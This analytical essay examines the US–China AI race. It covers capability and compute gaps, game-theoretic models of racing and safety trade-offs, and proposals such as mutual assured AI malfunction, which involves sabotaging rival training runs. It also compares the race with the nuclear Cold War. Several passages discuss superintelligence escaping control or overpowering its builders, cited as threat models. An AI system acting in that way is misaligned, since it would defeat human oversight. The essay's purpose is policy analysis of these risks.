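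Analysts usually calculate such a lag by taking a Chinese model's score on a test and finding when an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in September matches a score that an American model reached in May, the lag is four months. The result depends heavily on the test. When a test is nearly solved, all good models score about the same and the gap seems to vanish. Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. Release dates distort the result too, because a company that delays releasing a model for months appears less far ahead than it is. And when progress speeds up, a four-month lag means a larger difference in ability than it used to.

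Percentages can mislead even more. Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the performance gap at about 15% early in 2026, 9% in May and 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. Yet Stanford's *AI Index* put it at only 2.7% in March, so the two were presumably measuring different things. Both estimates predate the stronger models American companies released in November.

Stanford based this comparison on Arena, a website where people see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as in chess, and a model rated *d* points above another is expected to win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of their contests. With top ratings of around 1,500, a 2.7% gap is about 40 points, so voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time. The percentage itself means little because the zero on the scale is arbitrary. Adding 1,000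 points to every rating would cut the gap to 1.6%, but voters would still prefer the American model equally often.

Yu Xiaohui, a former head of a government telecoms research academy, told China Daily that Chinese models match foreign rivals in basic abilities but are weaker at demanding reasoning and at using software tools. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, ChinaTalk's staff thought it showed that Americans were wrong to believe they were pulling steadily ahead. Schneider nonetheless placed it below Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking. A model can therefore be close to the frontier in everyday use but well behind it in an ability that worries governments, such as hacking.

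A lag in months also doesn't show how fast China would progress without American help. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) separates capabilities that come from China's own compute, talent and data from those that depend on the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation. If the second group is large, Chinese labs could stay four months behind for years and still slow down as soon as American labs did. The distinction matters for proposals that American companies pause, because the usual objection is that China would overtake them.

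### Compute and money

The gap in compute appears much larger than the gap in models, but it's harder to measure. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about three-quarters of the performance of the world's known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Its database covered only 10% to 20% of the world total, so the true shares could be quite different. Both countries have also built much more since.

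A country's share also depends on whether one counts chips by where they are or by who uses them. Graylin and colleagues report that Chinese labs still train their best models largely on Nvidia hardware accessed through partners abroad. Counting by location assigns those chips to the host country, which understates what Chinese labs can use. Counting chips inside China can also overstate what the labs have, because Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the world's best, according to engineers there. Huawei partly makes up for this by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, at considerable expense.

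Official targets also need to be read with care. The city of Beijing wanted to add 50,000 petaflops of computing power in the second half of 2026, according to *China, long seen as the world's factory, is now building AI* (Deng, 2026). One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second. If the city uses the usual 16-bit measure, the target equals the computing power of roughly 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips, or about 0.3% of Stanford's estimate of the world total. The target counts only what the chips could do at full speed. Yu told China Daily that domestic chips often need different software, so developers lose time adapting their models.

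The investment figures look even more lopsided. American private investment in AI was 23 times China's in 2025. Chan cited estimates that American companies will spend $1 trillion or more on data centres and computing equipment in 2027. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

These numbers measure different things and shouldn't be added together. Private investment mostly means buying stakes in companies. It leaves out what Google or Alibaba spends from its own revenue and much Chinese state funding. The trillion dollars is a forecast. R. David Edelman, a former White House official who joined Chan on the podcast, warned that American companies announce far more data centres than they seem likely to finish. Much of the capacity will also serve existing customers rather than train new models. China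 has more spare electricity, and its engineers have had to learn to do more with fewer chips. Accounting for all this would narrow the gap, but the gap is so wide that it probably wouldn't close.

### Which race the evidence supports

If "race" only means that the two countries compete in AI, China is plainly in it. In the 30 days to October 7, 2026, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers switch between models, with about 85 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). The ranking is a fair sign of market success but a poor measure of ability, because OpenRouter's customers are not typical and a cheap model attracts heavy use whether or not it is the best. Edelman said that some American companies use Chinese models despite their unease, because these models cost about 5% as much as American ones.

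China's leaders do think competitively. Edelman agrees with Chan that "race" is too simple a word, but thinks the idea is "more baked into the dynamic in China" and that American politicians use it more to justify policies they already want. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes China as fighting "a much different war for AI supremacy", centred on state control and widespread use at home. The Trump administration also measures success partly by how widely people adopt American technology, so the two governments have similar goals in that respect.

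The evidence for a race to reach AGI first is much weaker, at least for the Chinese state. But critics of the race story should apply the same test to both countries. Washington has not pooled its companies' compute either, and Congress never funded the AGI programme that its advisory commission proposed in 2024. The Trump administration has allowed some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites this as evidence that the American government isn't consistently racing. In both countries it is mainly companies that are pursuing AGI. American companies have far more money to spend on it, and their government more often describes their work as a national race.

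It is uncertain how long a lead would last. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that if American labs reached superintelligence, Chinese labs would probably follow closely, just as other countries built the atomic bomb after the United States. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, finds that open models have consistently caught up with the frontier within months. However, IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* argues that a small lead could grow quickly once AI takes over AI research.

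Short lags so far are weak evidence about that situation, in which the country with more compute could run more AI researchers and more experiments. America's advantage in chips might then matter more than its few months' lead in models. This possibility supports fears of a decisive American or Chinese victory better than the present gap in test scores does. It also suggests that China is badly placed to win such a contest soon.

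### What a state-led sprint would look like

The clearest sign that China is running the same race as the United States would be an order moving chips from companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to a single project. This would be hard to hide completely, because the companies' cloud customers would lose capacity and the new site would need a lot of electricity. A sudden rush to buy every available foreign chip would be another sign, since Beijing would be giving up some of its self-reliance for speed.

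Another sign would be leading researchers from rival labs ceasing to publish and moving to the same employer. The party might also put a very senior leader in charge, as it did in 1962, when Premier Zhou Enlai took over a special committee for the nuclear weapons programme. A deadline and a budget for AGI in official plans would be a much stronger sign than another promise to explore it.

New state shareholdings, a larger chip fund or limits on model exports would be weaker evidence, because Beijing has other reasons for all of them. Even taking over a lab could be ambiguous. In a scenario by ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang, the government discovers that a company has built a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, keeps the full version for itself and partly nationalises the company. Three of Zhang's colleagues, including Schneider, each gave this a 15% chance. Another of the three, Aqib Zakaria,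 doubted that regulators would recognise such a model before its release, while Zhang thought regulators were probably in close contact with the labs.

A government takeover of a lab to keep a dangerous model away from criminals could look the same to outsiders as the start of a race. The government's next steps would help show its motive. Giving the lab many more chips and telling it to build a stronger successor would suggest a race, while holding back the next model until testers had examined it would make safety the likelier motive.

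## Why rivals may cut safety to stay ahead

Motives are hard to read from outside, so each government has to guess what the other is doing. If both guess badly, they may end up racing even though both would have preferred not to. Researchers have built simple mathematical models of this problem. The models can't predict what Washington or Beijing will do, but they help show what someone has to believe for racing, or restraint, to make sense.

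### The security dilemma

In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis explained how the security dilemma grows out of uncertainty. A state that can't tell whether a rival is preparing to defend itself or to attack tends to assume the worst and build up its own forces. The rival sees the build-up and reasons the same way. Each may come to fear facing a stronger enemy later, which can make an early attack look sensible.

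*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of separately written essays, applies this idea to AI. Sarah Kreps points out that AI lacks visible signs of strength such as missile counts, because progress lies in datasets, private code and computer clusters that outsiders struggle to assess. If the United States built a cluster to protect its networks from hackers, for example, Chinese officials might see many chips that could equally support an attack and order more of their own. Americans might then take that order as proof that China is racing.

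### Two payoff tables

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the race as a game in which two countries each choose a normal pace of development or a faster one that neglects safety. The country that builds AGI first receives a payoff *A*, and the other receives *B*. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one speeds up, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either country speeds up, both also lose *c*, which represents the danger of accidents, misuse or war.

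To illustrate the RAND researchers' model with numbers, suppose *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 0.25. If both hold back, each expects 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. If one races alone, it expects 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 2 − *c* = 8 − *c*, and the other expects 4 − *c*. If both race, each expects 6 − *c*.

With a shared cost of 1, the payoffs are as follows, with the American one first:

| | China holds back | China races |
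|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 3, 7 |
| United States races | 7, 3 | 5, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If China holds back, the United States gets 7 by racing and 6 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. The United States therefore does better by racing whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 5, although both would have got 6 by holding back.

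If the shared cost rises to 4, the table changes:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now the United States does better by holding back if China holds back (a payoff of 6 rather than 4), but better by racing if China races (2 rather than 0). Game theorists call this an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

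In the assurance game, the best choice for the United States depends on the probability *q* it assigns to China holding back. Restraint is worth 6*q* and racing is worth 4*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so restraint is better when *q* is above one half. With the other numbers unchanged, the general condition is that *q* exceeds 2/*c*, where *c* is the shared loss, so governments that both fear a disaster more need less trust in each other to hold back. At a shared loss of 10, for example, a 20% chance of Chinese restraint would be enough.

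Race framing can therefore produce the race it describes. If American officials think there is a 60% chance that China will hold back, they should hold back too. If a year of speeches and briefings lowers their estimate to 40%, racing becomes the better choice, even though nothing in Beijing has changed. Chinese officials then see the Americans racing and have good reason to follow, which seems to confirm the original warning about China. This is why it matters that the evidence of Beijing sprinting towards AGI is weak. Talk of a race can also lead officials to place a higher value on being first. If that value rises from 10 to 20, the second table turns back into a prisoner's dilemma.

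False reassurance is also dangerous, because in both tables the country that holds back while its rival races gets the worst result. People who warn about China are therefore pointing to a real risk.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a longer game, in which the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Each can threaten to race in every later round if the other breaks its word. This threat can keep both countries restrained even when cheating would benefit them in a single round, provided that careful development brings substantial benefits along the way and AGI probably won't arrive in the next round. If both governments think AGI is months away, the threat is a much weaker deterrent because little time remains to carry it out.

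### How a leader trades away safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), the best-known model of rivals cutting safety, predates the present race. It describes teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is *s*, its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

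A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. Its AI would then succeed with a probability of about *s* − *D*, so overtaking is worth about that much. If the follower stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability *s*, and the follower values that success at 1 − *e*. Staying behind is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*). The follower is indifferent when

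*s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which gives *s* = *D*/*e*.

The leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, because the follower would gain by overtaking if the leader took more precautions. The probability of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. Armstrong and colleagues reach the same formula and explain that, at this level, the follower's gain from winning doesn't make up for the extra risk.

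With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity falls to 0.4, the leader's safety level rises to 0.5 and the chance of disaster drops to 50%. The follower would then have to cut its own safety to 0.3 to overtake, which would be worth 0.3 to it. Staying behind is worth the same, because the follower has a 50% chance of a safe outcome that it values at 0.6. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, overtaking would be worth 0.4 and staying behind only 0.36, so the follower would cut its precautions and win. The leader's technical advantage is the same at both levels of enmity, so the extra 30 percentage points of risk come from hostility alone.

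Knowing the teams' capabilities can make the race more dangerous. For two teams with maximum enmity and capabilities that could fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 50% if neither team knows any capability, including its own, and about 67% if both teams know both capabilities. With five teams, the figures rise to 80% and 83%. Teams that discover they are nearly level have the most reason to cut corners.

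These percentages are not forecasts. The model assumes that each unit of safety reduces speed by the same amount, that all teams dislike each other equally and that only the winner's precautions matter. Teams choose once and can't negotiate. The model also can't represent a government that thinks a rival's victory would be worse than a disaster, because even at maximum enmity the two are equally bad.

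There is some evidence that AI companies behave as they would under the model. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI adviser, writes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each allowed them to relax safeguards if competitors did so. In 2023 companies sometimes held finished models back for many months before release, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks. Brundage accepts that better testing methods explain part of the change. These companies also compete mainly with one another, so the shorter tests are clearer evidence of the effect of commercial rivalry than of rivalry with China.

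### When disaster is worse than losing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes the assumption about disasters. It models two countries that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing carries a 15% risk that the winner loses control, while pausing carries none. A safe victory is worth 1, and in the harshest, winner-takes-all version, a safe defeat is worth 0. The cost of losing control can be any size.

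The formulas give two thresholds for two equally capable countries in a race where speed reliably brings victory. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both countries race. Between about 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in an assurance game, in which each prefers to pause only if it expects the other to pause too. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races, since a careful country still has some chance of winning and preventing the disaster. Doubling the uncertainty about who would win lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is then less certain to bring an advantage.

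A country that is well ahead may want to pause, while the one behind may race because it sees its only chance to overtake. This is a problem for proposals that the leader should slow down first.

Countries that "pause" in this model can still win, so in effect they develop superintelligence slowly and safely. A real ban would be harder to win support for, because it would deny both countries superintelligence while it lasted. Roussel and colleagues argue that the conditions for a pause may be closer than people assume, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government institutes since 2023. That evidence shows growing concern, but not how presidents and party leaders weigh a disaster against losing the race. Two of the seven researchers work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

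### The case for racing

People who want the United States to race can accept much of this. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead makes the leader safer. At maximum enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.8 lets the leader raise its safety level from 0.2 to 0.8. Leopold Aschenbrenner similarly argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead gives "room to maneuver", because the leader can use part of it to work on alignment, which means making AI pursue the goals its makers intend.

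Aschenbrenner's larger worry was that the first country to automate AI research would gain a decisive strategic advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes how the leader could use its AI to design and mass-produce weapons, such as drone swarms or enough interceptors to stop a nuclear attack. Eventually it could disarm its rivals with little harm to itself and forbid them to build powerful AI. Aschenbrenner thought this advantage would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". If China might gain such power and use it to make authoritarian rule permanent, American restraint is also a high-stakes gamble.

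Those who favor racing may still expect the competition to end. Aschenbrenner expected that once an American victory was certain, Washington would offer China a promise of non-interference and a share of the benefits in return for limits on dangerous AI. In an essay the same year, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its chip supply, develop AI quickly and slow its adversaries' access to chips. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the economic benefits with countries that supported it. Amodei hoped for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the position democracies held when the Soviet Union collapsed.

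This plan is attractive partly because a coalition can extend its lead by restricting chips, without skimping on its own precautions. But the restrictions may also increase enmity. The leader's safety level is *D*/*e*, its lead divided by the enmity, so if the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.3 while enmity grows from 0.4 to 1, the safety level falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The plan makes a disaster less likely only if the lead grows proportionally more than the enmity.

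Kreps defends speed for another reason. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which everybody expects AGI and nobody knows how close the others are. She compares it with the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between Washington and Moscow contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster transition would shorten the dangerous period, if governments could see some signs of each other's progress, such as test results and compute use. AGI might then help prevent wars, for instance by simulating how a rival would interpret a blockade.

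Kreps accepts that a country could lose out by opening up while its rival stays secretive. Openness could also prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding, but in the 2013 model it encourages close rivals to take fewer precautions. Brundage sees speed itself as the danger, because governments would have less time to agree on safety standards and check that others were following them.

### The case against racing

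In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from the racers' own premises that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. If both are true, a rival has a strong reason to stop the project before it succeeds, by force if necessary.

The leader has no easy options. If its rivals don't understand what is at stake, it has nobody to race against. It could try to hide the project, but the electricity, chips and researchers it needs would be hard to conceal. A rival might hold off from attacking because it expected to win, but then the race would be so close that the leader had no time to spare for safety. Espionage makes the problem worse, because the lead disappears if spies can steal the model, and a rival whose spies fail has more reason to attack.

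Superintelligence would also be hardest to control if it improved fast enough to outrun every rival, because that would leave little time to develop and test safeguards. A system able to defeat any army could also defeat the country that built it. Even if it stayed under control, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own country's courts and legislature. An American victory might therefore destroy American democracy, which it was supposed to protect.

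Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two powers are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. Their conclusion depends on both governments taking the dangers as seriously as the two authors do. One of their examples shows how fragile restraint could be. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, and that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers equally bad. Washington will then build it, and would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese project below 10%. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that their argument also doesn't apply to people who want a general technological lead over China without racing to build superintelligence.

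In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing has greater downsides and smaller benefits than its supporters think. The main promised benefit of racing is that it would stop an adversary from gaining a decisive strategic advantage. An agreement that stopped everyone from gaining such an advantage would also do this, with less danger. This is a good reply to those who fear Chinese dominance, but it requires an agreement that each side can check. Without one, a government may still think racing is the safer choice.

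In October 2026 they and Matthew Rendall extended the case in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which focuses on being overtaken, war and loss of control. The United States might lose a race it had provoked. Two governments might go to war because each thought it was stronger, since AI is hard to count and a hidden cyberattack can weaken a country without its leaders knowing. Pressure to act quickly could lead governments to automate more nuclear decisions, leaving people less time to correct a mistake. The dispute over Taiwan, with its chip factories, makes these risks worse.

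On loss of control, the paper cites a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. Its three authors accept that the danger is uncertain but consider it too serious to risk. They also doubt Aschenbrenner's plan for a deal after victory, which would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first and Washington cared enough about safety to use its lead well.

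They recommend that countries share their research on making AI safe, even with rivals. No country benefits when another loses control of its AI. The United States did something similar in the Cold War, when it told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing safety research could make a race less dangerous without requiring either country to give up its lead, though some of this research probably also helps developers build more capable models.

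Leonard Dung co-wrote the two critiques of racing and also worked on the model by Roussel and colleagues, so agreement among the three papers is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent studies would be.

### Would AI undo nuclear deterrence?

Most arguments about a decisive strategic advantage assume that advanced AI could defeat a nuclear power. The political scientist James Fearon doubts this in his essay for Kreps and colleagues. A country with nuclear weapons can deter an invasion if it could still destroy some of the attacker's cities after being hit first. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion, even by the United States.

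To overcome that protection, an AI-equipped attacker would have to destroy all of a rival's usable weapons at once or build a nearly perfect defence. Destroying the weapons would require finding submarines, mobile launchers and buried warheads at the same moment. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation nobody could rehearse, so even a very capable AI couldn't reliably estimate the odds. The defender could add decoys, disconnect its launch systems from outside networks and choose its moves at random. If the attacker's missile defences became excellent, the defender could smuggle small nuclear bombs into the attacker's country.

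Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AGI wouldn't let a country safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He expects greater danger from terrorists who use AI to make weapons and from campaigns that destroy trust within societies. AI might still help an attacker in a conventional war, for example by improving Chinese missile strikes on American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan.

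If Fearon is right, much of the military case for racing fails. The argument that racing would provoke a preventive war also weakens, because it depends on the same fear of being disarmed. The danger of losing control of AI would remain, and Fearon says he has no considered view on it.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* replies that an ability that is hard to imagine is not necessarily improbable. It adds that even a mistaken fear of a disarming strike could make leaders quick to fire in a crisis. Fearon thinks no sensible discussion of policy is possible if superintelligence may do anything the laws of physics allow. His argument is convincing against the particular weapons that Aschenbrenner and others describe. It is less conclusive about abilities nobody can yet specify, but those are also a poor reason for an expensive and dangerous race.

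### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published in March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed another way to prevent a dash for dominance. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, while Schmidt and Wang had both promoted the race with China, Wang as recently as that January. Yet all three warned that officials who feared falling behind might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control", and argued that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would invite attack.

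Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that the major powers should deter one another by threatening sabotage, an arrangement they call mutual assured AI malfunction. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that neither superpower could start a nuclear war and survive it. If one country tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would try to disable the project. They might begin with spying and then secretly corrupt a training run. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on power or cooling systems and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres.

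The proposal is attractive because it doesn't require the two governments to trust each other. In the first payoff table, a country gets 7 by racing alone and 6 if both hold back. If the threat of sabotage made racing alone worth less than 6, each country would do best to hold back when the other did, and the prisoner's dilemma would become an assurance game.

But sabotage has to happen before the rival succeeds, unlike nuclear retaliation, which can follow an attack. A state would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time, but AI progress is hard to see and there is no agreed point at which ordinary development becomes such a bid. The state might attack a harmless project or act too late. Cyberattacks might only delay the work, especially if the developer had copies of the model elsewhere. Bombing would mean attacking a nuclear-armed country over work that country could describe as civilian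 research. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* finds such an attack hard to imagine, but notes that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, points out that secret attacks are hard to deter by threatening retaliation because the victim may not know who was responsible. A government might also blame its rival for an ordinary technical failure.

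The proposal can revive the security dilemma. It works only if AI projects remain vulnerable to sabotage, but developers have good reasons to protect their models from thieves and terrorists. Mueller lists stronger and better-hidden facilities among the ways to discourage an attack. A rival that relies on sabotage could see the same precautions as preparation for a bid for dominance, and as a reason to strike before the work is finished.

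## How far the Cold War comparison holds

Mutual assured AI malfunction is one of many ideas about AI borrowed from the nuclear standoff between the United States and the Soviet Union. In February 2025 the American energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons noted in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026). The comparison fits the two governments' fears and ambitions fairly well but fits the technology and the economies behind it badly, and those differences affect what kind of agreement is possible.

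### A weapon and a general-purpose technology

Nuclear weapons belonged to governments from the start. DuPont and other companies helped build the first American bombs under government contract, but could not sell them. AI companies own their models and usually decide when to release them. Gibbons compares executives such as Sam Altman and Dario Amodei with the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch. In both cases one person's decision could harm millions. But a president's order goes down a military chain of command, whereas the harm from a released model would come later, through users the company may not control.

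Private ownership of AI complicates an agreement to limit it. Washington and Moscow could promise to limit missiles because they owned them. To limit AI, each government would also have to bind its companies through domestic law. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, argues that private ownership also has an advantage. Companies' standards and tests are already partly public, so negotiators can refer to them without exposing secret programmes.

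Satellites can photograph missile silos and bombers, while progress in AI, as Kreps noted, is hard for outsiders to assess. Chips are easier to count than models, but the same chips can serve an advertising company, a hospital or an army.

Nuclear warheads have only military uses, although the science behind them also produced power stations and medical isotopes. The superpowers could therefore scrap warheads without making their factories less productive. A broad limit on AI might slow growth across the economy. This is one reason AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* calls the nuclear analogy "conceptually flawed" as a basis for policy. The objection is weaker against narrow limits, such as a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons.

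### Two economies that trade

The Soviet and American economies were largely separate. Trade between them reached a high point of about $4.5 billion in 1979, or roughly $20 billion in today's money. American goods trade with China exceeded $580 billion in 2024. Even the chip industry depends on both countries. American companies design the leading AI chips, TSMC makes them in Taiwan with Dutch machines, and China refines most of the gallium and rare earths that the electronics industry needs.

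Each government therefore has a lot to lose from a complete break, and ways to hurt the other without using force. But trade doesn't guarantee peace. Britain and Germany were among each other's best customers when they went to war in 1914, after more than a decade of building battleships against each other. For arms control, the shared supply chain may matter more than the volume of trade. During the Cold War, each superpower had its own uranium and bomb factories, so neither could easily cut off the other's supply. But advanced AI chips come from a few companies, mostly in countries allied with or friendly to the United States.

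### Where the likeness is real

Fear of what the other side may be building in secret helps sustain both rivalries. Prestige also matters in both. The United States spent about $25 billion on the Apollo programme, though landing on the Moon brought little direct military benefit. In a 2022 study, Barnhart used the space race to suggest that a wish for status may also drive American and Chinese spending on AI.

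Both races may also give the first mover an advantage, but the nuclear case doesn't show that such an advantage lasts. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, yet it could not prevent a communist takeover in Czechoslovakia or the Soviet blockade of Berlin. It had few bombs at first, and using them against a former ally would have been hard to justify. People who expect more from superintelligence can reply that the leading country could copy software far faster than it could build bombs, and could use it without destroying cities.

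The AI race most resembles the Cold War in its military uses. AI can help armed forces analyse intelligence, recommend targets and direct units, as Lonergan (2026) explains in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*. Commanders already use it in Ukraine and the Middle East. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, Steckler (2026) describes AI-enabled command systems and cheap, semi-autonomous drones "reshaping battlefields" there.

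AI can also produce false alarms like those of the Cold War. In spring 2026 an analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report. The report wrongly indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme, and American forces prepared to intercept the ship. CNN broke the story, and Biddle (2026) retold it in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*. The headline exaggerates, since stopping one ship is several steps short of war. But the incident resembles one in November 1979, when a training exercise appeared on American warning screens as a real Soviet missile attack. Officers checked satellites and radar, which showed no missiles. Officers who receive an AI-written report also need an independent source to check it against.

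### Is it an "arms race"?

Many specialists object to the phrase "AI arms race" because most AI isn't a weapon. *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution* (Mecklin, 2019) called the comparison with the nuclear arms race "misleading on many fronts". The political scientist Heather Roff wrote in the same issue of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the phrase "misrepresents the competition going on among countries". Peter Asaro, a philosopher who campaigns against autonomous weapons, also discussed the phrase in *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019).

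In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) tested the term "arms race" against political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, in which two rivals of roughly equal strength both raise military spending abnormally fast because of each other. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5% a year after inflation, and growth during an arms race at more than 10%. Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the other conditions but not the one on spending. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget. In a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and said the real competition was over which armed forces could adopt the technology best.

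A new American budget request, if approved, would bring the rivalry closer to an arms race. In April 2026 the Pentagon asked for $54.6 billion for its autonomous warfare group, up from $225.9 million, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). Part of the increase is bookkeeping. Task & Purpose, a military news site, explained that the request gathers spending on all unmanned systems in one place, and many drones use little AI. But the whole defence request was 42% larger than the current budget, an increase far above Wallace's threshold. It would be an arms race in Wallace's sense only if Congress approved the money, rivalry with China were the reason for it, and China did the same. China's announced defence budget has recently grown by about 7% a year, though many analysts think it spends more than it announces.

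Scharre still thought the competition could be dangerous, because armed forces might hand more decisions to machines to keep up with a faster enemy, or put equipment into service before testing it properly. Rushed testing can be deadly even without AI. Under pressure to meet a schedule, developers of the American V-22 Osprey aircraft ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

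In *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, Geist (2016) defended the phrase "arms race" for military AI. Geist argued that such a race was already well under way, because AI research had long been closely linked to defence, and that governments should manage it. Geist also argued that a ban on "killer robots" would miss some of the riskiest military systems, because they don't select or attack targets themselves.

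Much of this dispute is about which kinds of AI competition the term "arms race" covers. It may become a fair description of American and Chinese military AI if spending on both sides rises sharply, but it describes competition over chatbots or factory robots poorly. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, objects instead that an ordinary arms race at least leaves a country better armed, whereas going faster on AI may not benefit even the country that does it.

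### What researchers take from nuclear history

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the most thorough survey of the nuclear comparison. Hatz searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that drew lessons for AI from nuclear history, strategy or regulation, and reviewed 43. They covered four areas: the early control of a new technology, security strategy, international institutions, and safety rules within countries. Most of the writers on strategy agreed that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, though its military part could include one.

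Hatz found that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can use terms from nuclear theory to describe deterrence and stability, and learn from failed policies what to avoid. Statesmen also once seriously discussed putting all dangerous nuclear work under international control, which makes equally radical proposals for AI harder to dismiss as absurd.

The survey is better evidence of how researchers use the analogy than of whether it is sound. Hatz included only works that drew lessons from nuclear history and made recommendations for AI, so writers who rejected the comparison altogether were less likely to qualify. Some writers also choose nuclear examples for convenience. The 2026 position paper *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* uses them partly because AI researchers already share intuitions about nuclear deterrence,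 which makes the examples easier to explain whether or not they fit AI.

### The Baruch Plan, 1946

In June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for the international control of atomic energy. A new authority would have owned or managed uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear plants, and inspected everything else. This would have made cheating easier to recognise, because any secret mine or plant would have been a violation in itself. No country could have vetoed the punishment of violators.

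Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States would give up its bombs only after a system of international control was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further without Soviet consent.

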